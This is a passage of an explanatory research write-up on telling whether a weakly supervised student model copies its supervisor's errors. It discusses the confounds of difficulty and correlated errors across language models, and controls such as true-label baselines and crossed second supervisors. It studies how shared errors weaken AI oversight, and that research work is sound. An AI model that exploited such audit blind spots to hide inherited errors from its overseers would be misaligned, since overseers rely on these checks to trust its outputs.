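| Questions | Supervisor's errors | Student's error rate where the supervisor is right | Student's error rate where the supervisor is wrong |
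|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 1% | 1% |
| Hard | 175 | 25% | 25% |
| All | 200 | 11% | 22% |

The overall gap of 11 points is more than three standard errors, so the audit would falsely detect copying. Probes on the student's output have the same weakness, because any dependence on S given the truth could come from examples that are hard for both the supervisor and the student.

Language models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors.

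Matching wrong answers on multiple-choice questions are therefore also weak evidence of copying. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

One control is to compare questions of similar difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) fitted a statistical model that assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation between language models can arise because they succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. The excess correlation shrank once the statistical model included difficulty.

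Another control is the earlier baseline, a copy of the student trained on true answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used it for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with students trained using the confidence loss. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the copy trained on true answers got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore gave the supervisor's wrong answer on 28.1% of questions that the same model could answer correctly when trained on true answers. Some of those errors may come from ordinary variation between training runs. The error rate of a second copy trained on true answers, measured on the same questions, would show how many.

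The same comparison shows a benefit of following the supervisor. When the supervisor was right and the copy trained on true answers was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the student gained from its supervisor. An audit that counts only copied errors would not show whether a penalty removed this benefit.

Matching questions on difficulty can't rule out a shared misconception, such as a plausible wrong answer that misleads both the student and its supervisor. A stronger control uses a second supervisor that has the same accuracy but wasn't used to train the student. If the student has copied its own supervisor, it should be wrong more often on questions that only its supervisor missed than on questions that only the second supervisor missed.

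Training a second student from the same pretrained model on the other supervisor's labels makes the test stronger. Each student should then do worse on the questions that only its own supervisor got wrong. Question difficulty and misconceptions from pretraining can't explain this reversal, because both students started from the same model and answered the same questions.

The test uses only errors that the supervisors don't share, because a shared error can't show which supervisor a student copied, or whether it copied at all. If each supervisor is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and they share 120 of those errors, each has 80 unique errors left, and the standard error at a rate of 50% rises to 5.6 points.
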